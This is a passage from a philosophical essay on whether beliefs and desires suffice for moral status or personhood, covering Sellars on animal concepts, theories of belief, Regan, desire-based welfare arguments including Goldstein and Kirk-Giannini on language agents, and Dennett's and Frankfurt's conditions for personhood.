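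Sellars denied that this is enough. He said the rat's responses to triangles would have to be much better integrated with the rest of its system before we could credit it with "even the most primitive concept of a triangle". In particular, φ must tend to lead to another state that is a primitive way of representing the thing as three-sided or as having pointed edges. Otherwise, φ "wouldn't be a state of representing something as a triangle".

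To see what this would involve, imagine that the rat has learned, from objects of other shapes, that it can get its teeth into a pointed corner but not into a curved edge. Somebody now gives it a wooden triangle to gnaw for the first time. If it goes straight for a corner after a glance at the whole shape, φ may have led it to expect something pointed. If φ never does anything except make the rat leap, it is only a trigger, like the state that sends a dog to the nearest unchecked door. (The rat might also just see the corner, so a real experiment would have to hide the corners after the first glance.)

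This requirement is a weaker version of Stich's point that beliefs combine freely with one another. Sellars required some connections of the right kind but did not say how many, so he left open the line between a trigger and a primitive concept.

Akagi thinks the rat that leaps already has a state that works like the whole sentence "This is triangular", but none that works like the word "triangular". Unlike the rat, a geometer can use the word in many other sentences and learn theorems about congruent triangles. The distinction is useful, but it seems to credit the rat with too much. As Akagi notes, Sellars said only that *if* the rat's state φ functions enough like our sentence, we can say that it means that this is triangular. By the requirements he went on to set, a rat that only leaps doesn't even represent the panel as a triangle. Akagi's distinction fits better with a rat that makes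 a few of the further transitions but couldn't do anything like geometry.

### From smoke to fire

Sellars distinguished two ways of moving from one representation to another. An animal might pass directly from a state that amounts to "smoke here" to one that amounts to "fire nearby". He called a system that can only make such transitions Humean, after David Hume, who explained much of our thinking by the association of ideas. An Aristotelian system can also represent the link itself, as "If there is smoke anywhere, there is fire nearby", and infer "fire nearby" from this conditional and "smoke here".

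It might seem that the Humean passage isn't really an inference, because nothing in it connects the smoke with the fire. But it would be a mistake to demand that every inference include its own rule as a premise. Koons and Sachs explain why with an argument from Lewis Carroll, which applies to smoke as follows:

1. Suppose that nobody can infer "fire nearby" from "smoke here" without the further premise "If there is smoke here, there is fire nearby".
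2. The reasoner now has two premises, and needs to get from them to the conclusion.
3. By the same standard, this step needs another premise, to the effect that if both of the first two are true, there is fire nearby.
4. Adding that premise creates yet another step, which needs a premise of its own, and so on forever.

So people must be able to make some inferences without representing the rule that permits them. Sellars had already drawn this conclusion about human reasoning. If it is right, a deer's step from smoke to fire can be an inference even though the deer has no thought of the form "if... then". But some associations are not inferences. The smell of smoke might also remind a deer of a stream only because it once drank there during a fire, and smoke is no evidence that a stream is near. Sellars counted as inferences the steps that make up an animal's strategy for finding things,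 and Akagi adds that evolution or learning must have selected them.

Being able to represent the link makes a difference to how inferences can be corrected. A bird learns that monarch butterflies taste foul by eating one, and Koons and Sachs think that only experience of this kind corrects nonhuman animals. A person who infers that something is a mammal because it is a fish can hear from someone else that the inference is bad, argue about it and give it up.

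The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Koons and Sachs cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello's observation that a chimpanzee might imagine what would happen if she tugged hard at a stick. She would be trying out a step before taking it, though not considering a general rule. And most human inferences are Humean. For example, people who smell smoke usually look for a fire without first thinking that smoke means fire.

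### Whether a Humean system has beliefs and desires

In "Mental Events", Sellars wrote that if φ functions enough like our sentence, we can say that φ-states stand for the proposition "that this is triangular". This sounds like a propositional attitude, or at least the part of one that has content. Later in the paper, though, he held back from saying that the rat has states that function as propositions. Akagi calls him "frustratingly vague and inconsistent" and proposes a way to reconcile the passages.

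Akagi's proposal depends on Sellars's account of what a proposition is. "The lion is tawny" is about lions in general, not about a special lion that exists in addition to the ordinary ones. Sellars thought that talk about "the proposition that this is triangular" is likewise about all the sentences and states that play a certain role. So to have a state that functions as a proposition, in this sense, is to have a thought about thoughts. On Akagi's reading, a rat can have a state that works like the sentence "This is triangular", but it cannot think about that thought or consider what follows from it.

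If that is all the rat lacks, it may still have beliefs. I can believe that it is raining without thinking about the proposition that it is raining, and a dog could believe in the same way that a ball is behind a door. Akagi's reading rules out beliefs about what follows from what, which are one kind of higher-order attitude, but it seems to leave room for the simple beliefs that step 1 requires.

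DeVries and O'Shea are more restrictive. According to Nelson, both relax the 1956 claim somewhat but still reserve concepts for language users. DeVries holds that having a concept takes more than a disposition, because the subject must use the concept knowingly. O'Shea describes animal cognition as "proto-conceptual" and suggests that Sellars had two systems of norms in mind: the norms of giving reasons, which apply to speakers, and the norms of biological function, which apply to speakers and other animals.

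Their strongest support in Sellars's own writing is a 1956 passage in which he said that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the space of reasons, the practice "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", and no rat can do that. The passage about the rat is harder for them, because when Sellars explained what the rat would need for the most primitive concept of a triangle, he asked for integration and primitive inferences but not language. O'Shea's "proto-conceptual" is a fair name for what such a rat would have. Whether it is enough for belief depends on whether believing that something is a triangle takes a concept in deVries's demanding sense or only a primitive one. A defender of the attitude criterion needs a primitive concept to be enough, and "Mental Events" allows this but does not prove it.

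Koons and Sachs are more willing to attribute mental states to animals. They think an adequate theory of the mind should allow for animals that represent the world without having concepts, and they focus mostly on how such animals act. For example, a hungry animal recognizes a landmark, heads for a certain bush, looks for berries there and eats them. They describe this as practical inference, which leads from how things are to what to do. The animal represents the berries as edible partly because seeing them leads it to eat.

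Sellars made this difficult by insisting that maps contain no words for actions. A road map may show that Chicago is northeast of Urbana, but it contains no instruction to go there. Koons and Sachs answer that his maps look purely descriptive only when we ignore the rest of the animal. Taken by itself, a state might represent a brown lion crouching in tall grass, but as part of an animal that tends to flee from such things, it represents a dangerous lion. They acknowledge that Sellars did not hold their view of practical inference, but argue that he should have. Their addition fits his claim that perceiving, inferring, wanting and acting are essentially connected.

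The lion example may not separate belief from desire. If seeing the lion as dangerous already moves the animal to flee, a single state may both describe and motivate, with no separate desire for safety. But Koons and Sachs also describe a rabbit that uses a landmark to find its way around. It goes toward shelter when it is in danger and toward a berry bush when it is hungry. The same information leads to different actions depending on what the rabbit needs, which is how beliefs behave when they combine with different desires.

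Sachs's *In Defense of Picturing* gives some reason for caution, because it treats picturing as a causal relation that we should not describe in terms of meaning or aboutness. Sachs also discusses the philosopher Paul Churchland, who extended Sellars's ideas into neuroscience. Churchland argued that babies learn rationally, but that we have no evidence that ascribing propositional attitudes to them is accurate or useful. He preferred to think of early cognition as maps that are more or less useful, rather than propositions that are true or false. On this view, a rat might represent its surroundings very well without having any beliefs.

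The contrast between maps and beliefs may be smaller than Churchland supposed. We can use a "that" clause to describe a road map, as when we say that, according to the map, Chicago is northeast of Urbana. If an animal's map has parts that refer and characterize, as Sellars thought, we can describe it this way too, though we may need a great many clauses to cover everything on it. The clauses might still fit badly, because an animal's map may divide up the world differently from English. Armstrong and Stich disagreed about this problem. Sellars warned that we might be unable to classify some animals' states by comparing them with our sentences, but he thought such states could still have roles.

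Nelson goes furthest in relaxing Sellars's 1956 claim, psychological nominalism. By 1981 Sellars was applying his dot quotes to the states of animals as well as to words. Nelson concludes that psychological nominalism should make awareness of abstract things depend on having concepts, whether or not the creature has a language. Nelson suggests identifying which animals have concepts by looking for tasks that picturing alone cannot solve, and argues that some birds have succeeded at one.

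Sellars's text supports the first part of this reading better than the second. He clearly extended functional roles beyond language. But as a reviewer of Nelson's article pointed out, he distinguished kinds of representational system mainly by whether they have logic, and a bird could solve a task that goes beyond picturing without being able to represent a rule of inference. Nelson suspects that Sellars meant "logic" broadly enough to cover the birds, but leaves the argument for later work. Step 1 doesn't depend on whether Nelson is right, because it requires states that support inferences, not states that go beyond picturing.

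### Whether Sellars fell into the Myth of the Given

Another objection, which Akagi attributes to Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom, is that Sellars's whole account of animals falls into the Myth of the Given. In 1960 Sellars had sharply distinguished picturing, a causal relation between physical states and things in the world, from signifying, which belongs to reasoning and language. A rat's φ-state is a physical state with causes and effects, and the rat can't give reasons for anything. So when Sellars said that φ might mean that this is triangular, he seemed to treat it as both a mere effect of the triangle and a move in reasoning, which is the mixture he had criticized others for believing in.

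Akagi replies that a state can have a functional role without belonging to the space of reasons. The reply goes back to clocks and bees:

1. Sellars had held since the 1950s that words get their roles from patterns of use, and that a pattern can be correct or incorrect even if nobody follows a rule.
2. Evolution and learning select patterns in animals too, so an animal's transitions can also meet or miss a standard.
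3. An animal's states can therefore have roles, and we can classify them by comparing them with English sentences.
4. The comparison does not put those states in the space of reasons, because the animal cannot represent its own transitions and so cannot justify them.

This does seem to clear Sellars of the charge. Defenders of the Given held that a sensation could justify a belief without concepts. Sellars's rat has a state that guides its movements and leads to other states, but he never claimed that the rat could use that state to justify anything.

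The reply mainly shows that Sellars was consistent. Akagi says that if Sellars went wrong in 1981, the mistake was already in his early philosophy of language. One could still doubt that natural selection creates real standards. Perhaps it only explains why bees dance as they do, and people call some dances correct. Koons and Sachs come close to this view when they deny that a bird ought not to eat monarch butterflies, since it breaks no norm by eating one. But a bird that takes a monarch for good food is mistaken even if no one could blame it, and a belief only has to be capable of being mistaken. A skeptic who rejects even this will also have trouble with Sellars's account of children, because on that account they start to speak by falling into patterns they do not yet understand.

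"Mental Events" is about what it takes to represent things and make inferences, and Sellars draws no conclusion in it about the moral status of animals. Someone could accept that a rat believes there is food to the left and wants to get to it, without thinking that this is a reason to treat the rat well.

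## The view that beliefs and desires are enough for moral status

The attitude criterion is the view that having beliefs and desires is enough for moral status. Its defenders need a theory on which creatures without a public language can have beliefs and desires. They also need an argument that beings with beliefs and desires in this sense matter morally.

### Three theories of belief

Suppose a crow hides a nut under a stone. A few hours later it gets hungry, flies back, turns over the stone and eats the nut. It seems to have believed that the nut was under the stone. There are three main kinds of theory about what would make this true, and none obviously requires the crow to speak.

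On a representational theory, a belief is an inner state with a content and the right causes and effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote three conditions from Jerry Fodor. Beliefs and desires must be semantically evaluable, which for a belief means that it can be true or false. They must have causal powers. And the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalization is that someone who wants a thing and believes it is in a certain place will tend to go there. So to believe that the nut is under the stone, the crow needs a brain state that is true if the nut is there and false if a squirrel has taken it. This state must help cause the crow's flight back. If the crow sees the squirrel leave with the nut, the state should change and the crow should look elsewhere.

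Fodor also thought that these states are like sentences in a language of thought, with parts that combine by rules. On this hypothesis, the crow has an inner symbol for the nut, and uses the same symbol whether it thinks the nut is under the stone or in a tree. But someone can accept the three conditions without accepting inner symbols. A map like the ones Sellars described could meet these conditions, since it can show the nut in the wrong place and lead the crow there.

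Dispositional theories explain beliefs and desires by what a being tends to do, regardless of what goes on inside it. On Robert Stalnaker's version, believing something means tending to do what would get you the things you want if that belief, along with your other beliefs, were true. Desiring something means tending to do what would make it happen if your beliefs were true. When the crow is hungry, it is disposed to turn over the stone, which would get it food if the nut were there.

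Because belief and desire are defined in terms of each other, we can't infer much from a single flight. Perhaps the crow has forgotten the nut and is looking for insects. We would have to see what it does in other situations. Suppose it watches someone move the nut to a second stone. If it wants the nut, it should go there, but if it wants insects, it has no reason to. Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also include dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a crow that behaved and reasoned in the right ways but felt nothing would be a borderline case of a believer.

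Interpretationists think that a being has beliefs if we can make good sense of its behavior by ascribing them. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. We treat the crow as a rational agent, work out what it should believe given what it has seen and what it should want given its needs, and predict that it will do what makes sense given both. Dennett calls anything we can usefully predict this way an intentional system, and he holds that a system whose behavior the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, he adds that the strategy must explain the system better than treating it as a mere physical object or artifact would, a condition meant to exclude thermometers. Davidson was also an interpretationist, but he thought that behavior without speech leaves too much unsettled, so the crow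 would count as a believer for Dennett but not for him.

The theories can disagree about an animal whose representations conflict. Suppose one of the crow's inner states represents the nut as under the stone, another represents the same nut as in a tree, and the two never interact. Shea observes in *Representation and Agency* that approaches based on patterns of behavior require some coherence among a being's representations, while approaches based on real inner states do not. A representationalist could therefore say that the crow has two conflicting beliefs, but an interpretationist might find no good answer to what it believes.

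In ordinary cases, though, representations that support inference should satisfy all three theories if they are connected widely enough. They give the crow inner states of the kind Fodor describes, and these states produce the dispositions Stalnaker looks for and the predictable behavior Dennett looks for. Step 1 of the argument therefore doesn't depend on choosing among the three theories, although it does require Davidson to be wrong about speech.

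### Regan's subjects-of-a-life

Tom Regan's case for animal rights has a moral argument that starts from a longer list of mental features. Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, sets out what Regan thinks a being must have to be a subject-of-a-life:

- beliefs and desires
- perception
- memory
- a sense of the future, including its own future
- an emotional life
- sentience
- interests, both in what it wants and in what is good for it
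- the ability to initiate action
- a psychological identity over time
- well-being, so that its life can go well or badly for it

Some of these more or less come with beliefs and desires. It is hard to see how the crow could believe that the nut is under the stone without perceiving and remembering things, and if its belief and desire make it fly there, it has initiated an action. But it could have the belief and the desire without having emotions, feeling pleasure or pain, or thinking about its own future. It could also lack a psychological identity over time, if its mental states weren't connected from one week to the next. Whether having desires is enough to give it well-being is a question for theories of welfare.

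Regan holds that a subject-of-a-life must have every item on the list, and that being one does not come in degrees. He treats the condition as sufficient for moral status but not necessary. According to Wilcox, Regan argues for the condition by comparing adult mammals with human moral agents. Human moral agents have moral status, and adult mammals resemble them in all these ways and can suffer similar harms. He concludes that adult mammals also have moral status, and that both groups must have it because of what they share.

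The weakness of this argument is that humans and other mammals also share traits that don't matter morally, such as lungs. We need a reason to think that the listed traits are the ones that matter and that all of them are needed together. Wilcox objects that an animal with every listed trait except a sense of its own future would fail the condition because of a fairly small difference. Regan can answer that such an animal may have moral status on some other ground. But if that ground gives the animal much the same protection, and every subject-of-a-life also meets it, the long list is unnecessary.

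This objection seems right, and it favors a shorter list. Wilcox suggests that the important item is what Regan calls preference autonomy, the ability to choose among one's preferences and act to satisfy them. Suppose the crow is shut in a comfortable cage, where it feels no distress but cannot go where it wants. If this wrongs the crow, the reason seems to be that it frustrates the crow's desires. Wilcox then asks whether confinement would also wrong a being that had desires but no feelings. If confinement is wrong because it frustrates desires, it seems arbitrary to say that it can wrong only beings with feelings.

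It may not be arbitrary, however. A match needs both friction and oxygen to light, and desires might similarly matter only in a being that can also feel. Wilcox considers requiring both, but prefers a single condition because it is simpler. Wilcox proposes agency, the capacity to act on motivating reasons, which involves beliefs and desires. This is close to the attitude criterion, but Wilcox counts consciousness as part of agency and argues that every sentient being has agency. The crow would qualify, but a being that had beliefs and desires without any experience would not.

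### From desire to welfare

A more direct argument for the status version uses the idea of welfare, or how well a life goes for the one who lives it:

1. Satisfying a being's desires makes its life go better for it, and frustrating them makes its life go worse.
2. If something can be good or bad for a being in this way, the being is a welfare subject, meaning that its life can go better or worse for it.
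3. If a being is a welfare subject, other people have a moral reason, for its own sake, not to make its life go worse.
4. So any being with desires has moral status.

Beliefs matter here mainly because they help a being have desires and act on them. Frey accepted that interests depend on desires, and avoided concluding that animals have interests only by denying that they have desires.

A thought experiment about an experience machine gives some support to the first step. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, but once inside you could no longer satisfy your desires in the real world. Many people think that life in the machine would be much worse for them, even though it would feel wonderful. If they are right, welfare depends on more than how a life feels. The desire theory of welfare, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, explains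 why. It also implies that the crow could be worse off as soon as somebody steals its nut, before it finds out.

Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, explains why some philosophers conclude that a welfare subject need not be conscious. A person can want for years to take a holiday in the Seychelles while hardly ever thinking about it. The desire exists throughout without affecting what the person experiences. Mogensen adds that, on the mainstream view, even a being with no conscious states can have desires. On this argument, such a being would have moral status if it wanted anything.

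One can deny the second step, even though it looks trivial. Scoring a goal improves a team's position only if the team is in the match. Similarly, perhaps getting what one wants improves one's life only if one is already a being whose life can go well, and sentience is what makes one such a being. Mogensen mentions this possibility but sets it aside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against it when they apply the argument to AI.

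### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on language agents

*AI Wellbeing* is about language agents, which are AI systems that add memory, planning and tools to a language model. A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, it cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself, so other software has to store information and decide what to send to the model.

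Their main example comes from a 2023 project by Park and colleagues, who built characters that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and then works roughly as follows:

1. The character receives descriptions of its surroundings in English, and the software saves them in a file called the memory stream.
2. The language model scores the memories for importance and picks out those that bear on the present situation.
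3. The model also draws general conclusions from them, for instance about the character's values, and adds these to the file.
4. The model uses the character's goals and memories to write a plan for the day, which the character follows unless something happens to change it.

One character in Smallville had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the town's residents, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions. Smallville ran on GPT-3.5, an early model that is very weak by today's standards. Far more capable agents are now in wide use, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes these, too, as language models inside software that handles memory, planning and tools.

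Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the party planner has beliefs and desires on almost every major theory. The best candidate for a belief that another resident is coming to the party is a sentence in the memory stream with that content. The best candidate for a desire is a sentence that begins "You desire that". These sentences have contents, affect what the character does, and combine much as we would expect from everyday psychology. They therefore meet Fodor's conditions, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the character's language of thought is English.

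The character also has the dispositions that Stalnaker requires, since it tends to act in ways that would bring about a successful party if its beliefs were true. An interpretationist would have trouble explaining its many conversations without mentioning the party. The main theories on which it might lack beliefs or desires are those that make experience part of having them. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it, a character that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could probably learn that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

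Even if all this is correct, it doesn't show that there can be beliefs without language. The character stores its beliefs, goals and plans as English sentences, and a language model trained on human writing does its reasoning. A lingualist could accept everything Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say about it and still deny that the crow believes anything. Their case concerns attitudes without consciousness, whereas the crow has no language but may well be conscious. AI systems that represent things without using language raise a separate question.

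#### How the theories of welfare apply

Hedonism, one of the three main theories of welfare, holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. In the accepted version of their *Asian Journal of Philosophy* paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume for the sake of argument that language agents would have no welfare if hedonism were true. They think this may concede too much, because some philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire.

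On the desire theory, the party planner's life goes better if the party takes place. On an objective list theory, things such as knowledge and achievement are good for someone whether or not the person wants them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents can have some of these goods. They mention Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When Voyager works out how to make a new item, it saves the instructions and can use them later as a step in making items that are harder to make. They suggest that if developing one's abilities is good for a being, Voyager's existence could go well.

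#### Why they reject the consciousness requirement

Many people will say that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this the Consciousness Requirement and consider three ways to support it. The first is to hold that only experiences affect welfare, but the experience machine thought experiment suggests otherwise. The second is to hold that every particular good, including knowledge and satisfied desire, involves consciousness. They reply that most theories of knowledge and desire don't require consciousness. The third is to hold that consciousness is necessary for having any welfare, so that a being without it could have satisfied desires but wouldn't benefit from them.

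They argue against the entry condition with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose that its satisfied desires do it no good, and that it then gains one permanent experience, of a plain white visual field. It is now conscious, so it meets the entry condition, and its satisfied desires should suddenly start to benefit it. This seems absurd, because the white field has nothing to do with anything the zombie wants. It seems no less absurd if the permanent experience is a mild pleasure instead.

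They also point out that a person's life can improve during dreamless sleep if something the person wants happens in the meantime. One could reply that a welfare subject only has to be capable of consciousness, which a sleeping person is. But then, they say, a being that was capable of consciousness but never conscious could have welfare, which makes the requirement much less appealing.

The zombie argument counts against consciousness as a bare entry condition, but it leaves open the view that a satisfied desire benefits someone only if the desire itself involves feeling. On that view, too, the white field would make no difference, because it isn't a feeling about anything the zombie wants. Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* defends the consciousness requirement against their arguments. The dispute is part of a larger one about whether thought without feeling can matter at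 all.

#### Puppets and probabilities

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add one condition of their own, to avoid ascribing beliefs to characters in novels. A puppet might behave as if it had beliefs, but each movement is explained by the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about what the puppet should do. They propose that a being has beliefs and desires only if its behavior can't be explained in this way. The party planner could fail this condition, because if the language model has its own beliefs and desires about what the character should do, the character may be the model's puppet. They answer that an AI system would then still have beliefs and desires, but that system would be the model rather than the agent.

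They claim only that there is a significant chance that some existing AI systems have welfare, and they think it is reasonable to put that chance at 10 percent or more. It would clearly be wrong to press a button to win ten dollars if it had a 10 percent chance of torturing a real person and a 90 percent chance of only making a dummy jerk about. For the same reason, they think people should be very careful about how they treat these AI systems.

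### Whether these states are really beliefs and desires

One objection comes from psychofunctionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects. Psychofunctionalists rely on the science of human psychology to find out what the roles of belief and desire are. For instance, if human beliefs depend on a particular way of storing and updating memories, then a system that stores sentences in a file might have nothing that plays that role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge in one version of the paper that a psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have beliefs because their internal workings are so unlike ours. They also note that critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic.

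The charge of chauvinism is fair if the theory requires every detail of human psychology, since it would then exclude any alien with a differently organized mind. A more moderate psychofunctionalist could require only the broad features of human belief and desire. The crow would have a good chance of meeting this standard, because it learns from experience and its hunger changes how it uses what it has learned. It is harder to judge whether the party planner would meet it, because nobody designed it to work like a human brain.

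A different objection grants that the party planner has a goal but denies that this goal is the kind of desire that matters. Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. You wake every morning with a strong desire for an injection and, because you always have a supply, you satisfy it at once. You satisfy many more desires than before, but your life is no better. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, concludes that a desire counts toward well-being only if you are genuinely attracted to its object, not merely disposed to try to get it. In his example, two friends both crave the last slice of pizza, and one lets the other have it because this seems selfless. In the behavioral sense he does what he most wants, but he gives up something that would have been good for him.

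Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can explain genuine attraction without mentioning feelings. An addict's craving comes straight from the drug and doesn't respond to reasoning about the addict's goals as a whole. But the party planner invites people because it has reasoned that this will help the party, so its disposition to invite them could count as genuine attraction.

This explanation applies to the steps the character takes toward its goal, but not to the goal itself, which the character did not reach by reasoning. It also seems to be wrong about the pizza. The friend who gives up the slice may have thought carefully about what matters most to him, and his choice may fit his goals as a whole, but he isn't attracted to going without pizza. Mogensen thinks that attraction involves a positive emotion, or at least a disposition to have one, and that having desires is therefore not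 enough to make a being a welfare subject.

Patrick Butlin argues that a goal must do more than guide behavior to be a desire. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he adds two conditions, partly because of Warren Quinn's case of a man with a pointless urge to turn on radios. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, where an action counts as a success or failure depending on whether it serves the goal. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as when people give up a wish that keeps interfering with their other wishes. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals in advance. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of all three theories of welfare do not imply that current AI systems have welfare.

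Butlin's second condition may not be necessary for desire, since someone could have a single fixed wish from birth and still want it to come true. But animals seem to fit both his account and Heathwood's fairly well. If the crow finds its hiding place empty day after day, it will probably stop wanting to go there, and it may well be eager for the nut in a way that the party planner isn't eager for the party. The argument from welfare is therefore more convincing for crows than for the characters in Smallville. But it is convincing partly because of the eagerness, which is more than a state that stands for something and leads to other states. A defender of the attitude criterion must either include something like eagerness in the definition of desire, which makes step 1 harder to establish, or leave it out, which makes step 3 harder to establish.

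### Why the argument does not reach personhood

If the argument from welfare works, it shows that a being with desires has some moral status, but not how much. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that it would be wrong to lower an AI system's welfare "without producing an offsetting benefit". This permits people to harm the system whenever the benefit to others is large enough. A person has much stronger protection, at least on the common view that it is wrong to kill one human being to save several others. A utilitarian may reject that view, but would then have no need for a special moral rank for persons, and so no reason to give the crow that rank.

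The argument also makes the strength of a being's claims depend on what it has to gain or lose. A crow that wants a nut loses something if it doesn't get one, but a woman with plans for the next forty years seems to lose far more if she dies tomorrow. Full moral status is equal for everyone who has it, so it can't simply measure the number or strength of someone's desires. Regan gives all subjects-of-a-life equal standing, which brings his view closer to the personhood version. But he gives it to beings that have everything on his list, and beliefs and desires are only one item.

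Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some ethical theories, such as those in the Kantian tradition, put less weight on welfare than on autonomy and rights. They say the crucial question for these theories is whether having beliefs and desires is enough for the relevant kind of autonomy or rights, but they do not try to answer it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar adopt John Rawls's view that a person needs a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Roughly, a person must be able to act on fair terms of cooperation, and to form and revise a view of what is worth pursuing. They argue that a system without feelings could in principle have both capacities, but they think today's AI agents have neither. The crow may want its nut very much, but its search gives no evidence that it could ask whether the nut is worth wanting or whether it has a fair claim to it.

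## The view that persons must also reflect and answer for their reasons

Many philosophers think a person must be able to examine its own beliefs and desires or answer for them to others. On this view, a crow that wants a nut but can't ask whether the nut is worth wanting is not a person. Most of these philosophers could accept that crows have beliefs, and even that crows matter morally, and would reject only the personhood version of step 3.

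### Dennett's six conditions

Dennett collects six conditions that philosophers have proposed for being a person, and argues that each is necessary on some interpretation:

1. A person is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to a person.
3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the stance that others take toward it.
4. A person can reciprocate, by taking that stance toward others.
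5. A person can communicate verbally.
6. A person is conscious in a special way, which Dennett takes to be a kind of self-consciousness.

Dennett groups together rationality, having attitudes and being the object of the intentional stance, because taking that stance toward a being involves ascribing attitudes to it and assuming that it is rational. The other conditions build on these in sequence. Only a being with attitudes can reciprocate, only one that can reciprocate can communicate verbally, and only one that can communicate verbally can have the special kind of self-consciousness.

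Having beliefs and desires isn't sufficient for personhood because too many things meet that condition, including Dennett's potted ivy and, in a small way, trees. Lighting a small fire under an apple tree in late fall can "trick" it into blossoming, as if it had come to think that it was spring.

Dennett doubts that anyone can explain what "really" adds to the proposal that persons, unlike trees, are intentional systems that *really* have beliefs. If real beliefs are only those a believer can put into words, or is aware of having, then many human beliefs are not real. Speech and awareness also already appear further down his list.

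Defenders of the attitude criterion can exclude trees more easily, since they require representations that support inference. Dennett's chess computer is harder to exclude because it represents the board and works out what would follow from each move, yet nobody thinks it is a person. Defenders would have to say that it doesn't want to win in the sense that matters, which again makes their criterion depend on more than representation and inference.

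### The dog that scratched at the door

To reciprocate, a being must have higher-order attitudes, such as a belief about what somebody else wants. Dennett asks whether any animal's behavior forces us to ascribe these. A dog that begs for its supper may want its master to believe that it is hungry, or it may treat begging as a way to get supper, just as people put a coin in a candy machine without expecting the machine to form a belief about what they want. Dennett recommends the simpler explanation whenever it predicts the behavior equally well.

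Peter Ashley sent Dennett a more promising case in a letter. Ashley was sitting in the only chair in which his dog was allowed to sleep. The dog lay in front of him and whimpered, but he did not get up. She then went to the front door and scratched at it. When Ashley came to let her out, she ran back across the room and climbed into the chair.

The dog seems to have wanted Ashley to believe that she wanted to go out, which is a desire about a belief about a desire. Dennett explains why deception would be good evidence for such attitudes. Since the dog didn't want to go out, we can explain why Ashley got up only by mentioning his false belief that she did. If she planned the trick, it seems she must have been thinking about his belief too.

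But Dennett offers a simpler explanation. The dog has probably scratched at the door many times, and each time Ashley has come to open it. She could have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door, which requires only a belief about what he does, not about what he thinks. The trick would be harder to explain this way if she had tried something new, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously, but Dennett finds it highly implausible that a dog would do this.

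The simpler explanation still leaves the dog with quite a lot. She has to put together the facts that scratching brings Ashley to the door and that the chair is empty when he is at the door, and then use them to get the chair. This looks like inference in the service of a desire, so she could meet the attitude criterion while failing Dennett's test for reciprocity. (One anecdote can't establish even this. Perhaps she really did want to go out, and changed her mind when she saw the empty chair.)

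Dennett also discusses low-nesting birds that pretend to have a broken wing, which lures predators away from the nest. A bird is unlikely to have trained the predator, so the explanation he gave for Ashley's dog doesn't apply. But the trick is instinctive and rigid, and birds perform it even when they have better reasons to stay on the nest. Dennett nevertheless ascribes higher-order attitudes to the bird, because we explain why the trick evolved by saying it gives predators false beliefs. He doesn't think anything inside the bird has to represent those beliefs. He had once been tempted to think that higher-order attitudes require language, and the bird is part of his reason for doubting it.

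Anyone who thinks attitudes are inner states will find this too generous. The flapping evolved because it gives predators false beliefs, and this explanation would hold equally well if the sight of a fox simply triggered the flapping.

### From speaking to answering for oneself

Dennett uses Paul Grice's theory of meaning to argue that speech requires higher-order attitudes. He imagines leaving china his daughter has broken where his wife will see it. He intends his wife to learn something, but the plan works even if she never realizes that he had anything to do with it. Telling her, however, works by getting her to recognize what he is trying to make her believe. So a speaker must intend the listener to recognize the speaker's intention. Dennett accepts that people are rarely conscious of this intention, but thinks they must have it.

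This nearly reverses Davidson's view that a creature gets the concept of belief only by communicating. If Dennett is right, a lack of language doesn't show that an animal cannot think about what others think.

Language also matters for responsibility. Dennett takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that people are responsible for an action only if they were aware of it under the relevant description. A man who locks a storeroom without knowing that a colleague is inside knows that he is locking a door, but not that he is locking someone in. He therefore cannot give reasons for locking her in, though he may still be to blame if he should have checked. Someone who can give reasons can also listen to them, and may give up a plan when others argue against it. Dennett thinks we can't hold a being responsible in matters where it can't listen to reason.

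Harry Frankfurt added a further requirement in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), where he argued that persons have desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. He compared two drug addicts. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to stay clean, but usually gives in to the craving. The other has the same craving but no preference about which desires to act on. Frankfurt called the second addict a wanton, and held that a wanton is not a person. A wanton might be very good at working out how to get the drug, so on his account the ability to make inferences is not enough for personhood.

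Not every desire about a desire is the kind Frankfurt requires. Someone might want to feel a craving for heroin, just to know what it is like, without wanting to act on it. Dennett adds that people who try to change their desires must treat themselves as they would someone else, by arguing with, bribing or threatening themselves. In a footnote he mentions that dogs at stud sometimes arouse themselves, apparently to strengthen their desire to mate. He thinks this doesn't count, because the dog changes its desire physically, as a person might by taking a pill, without appealing to its own reason.

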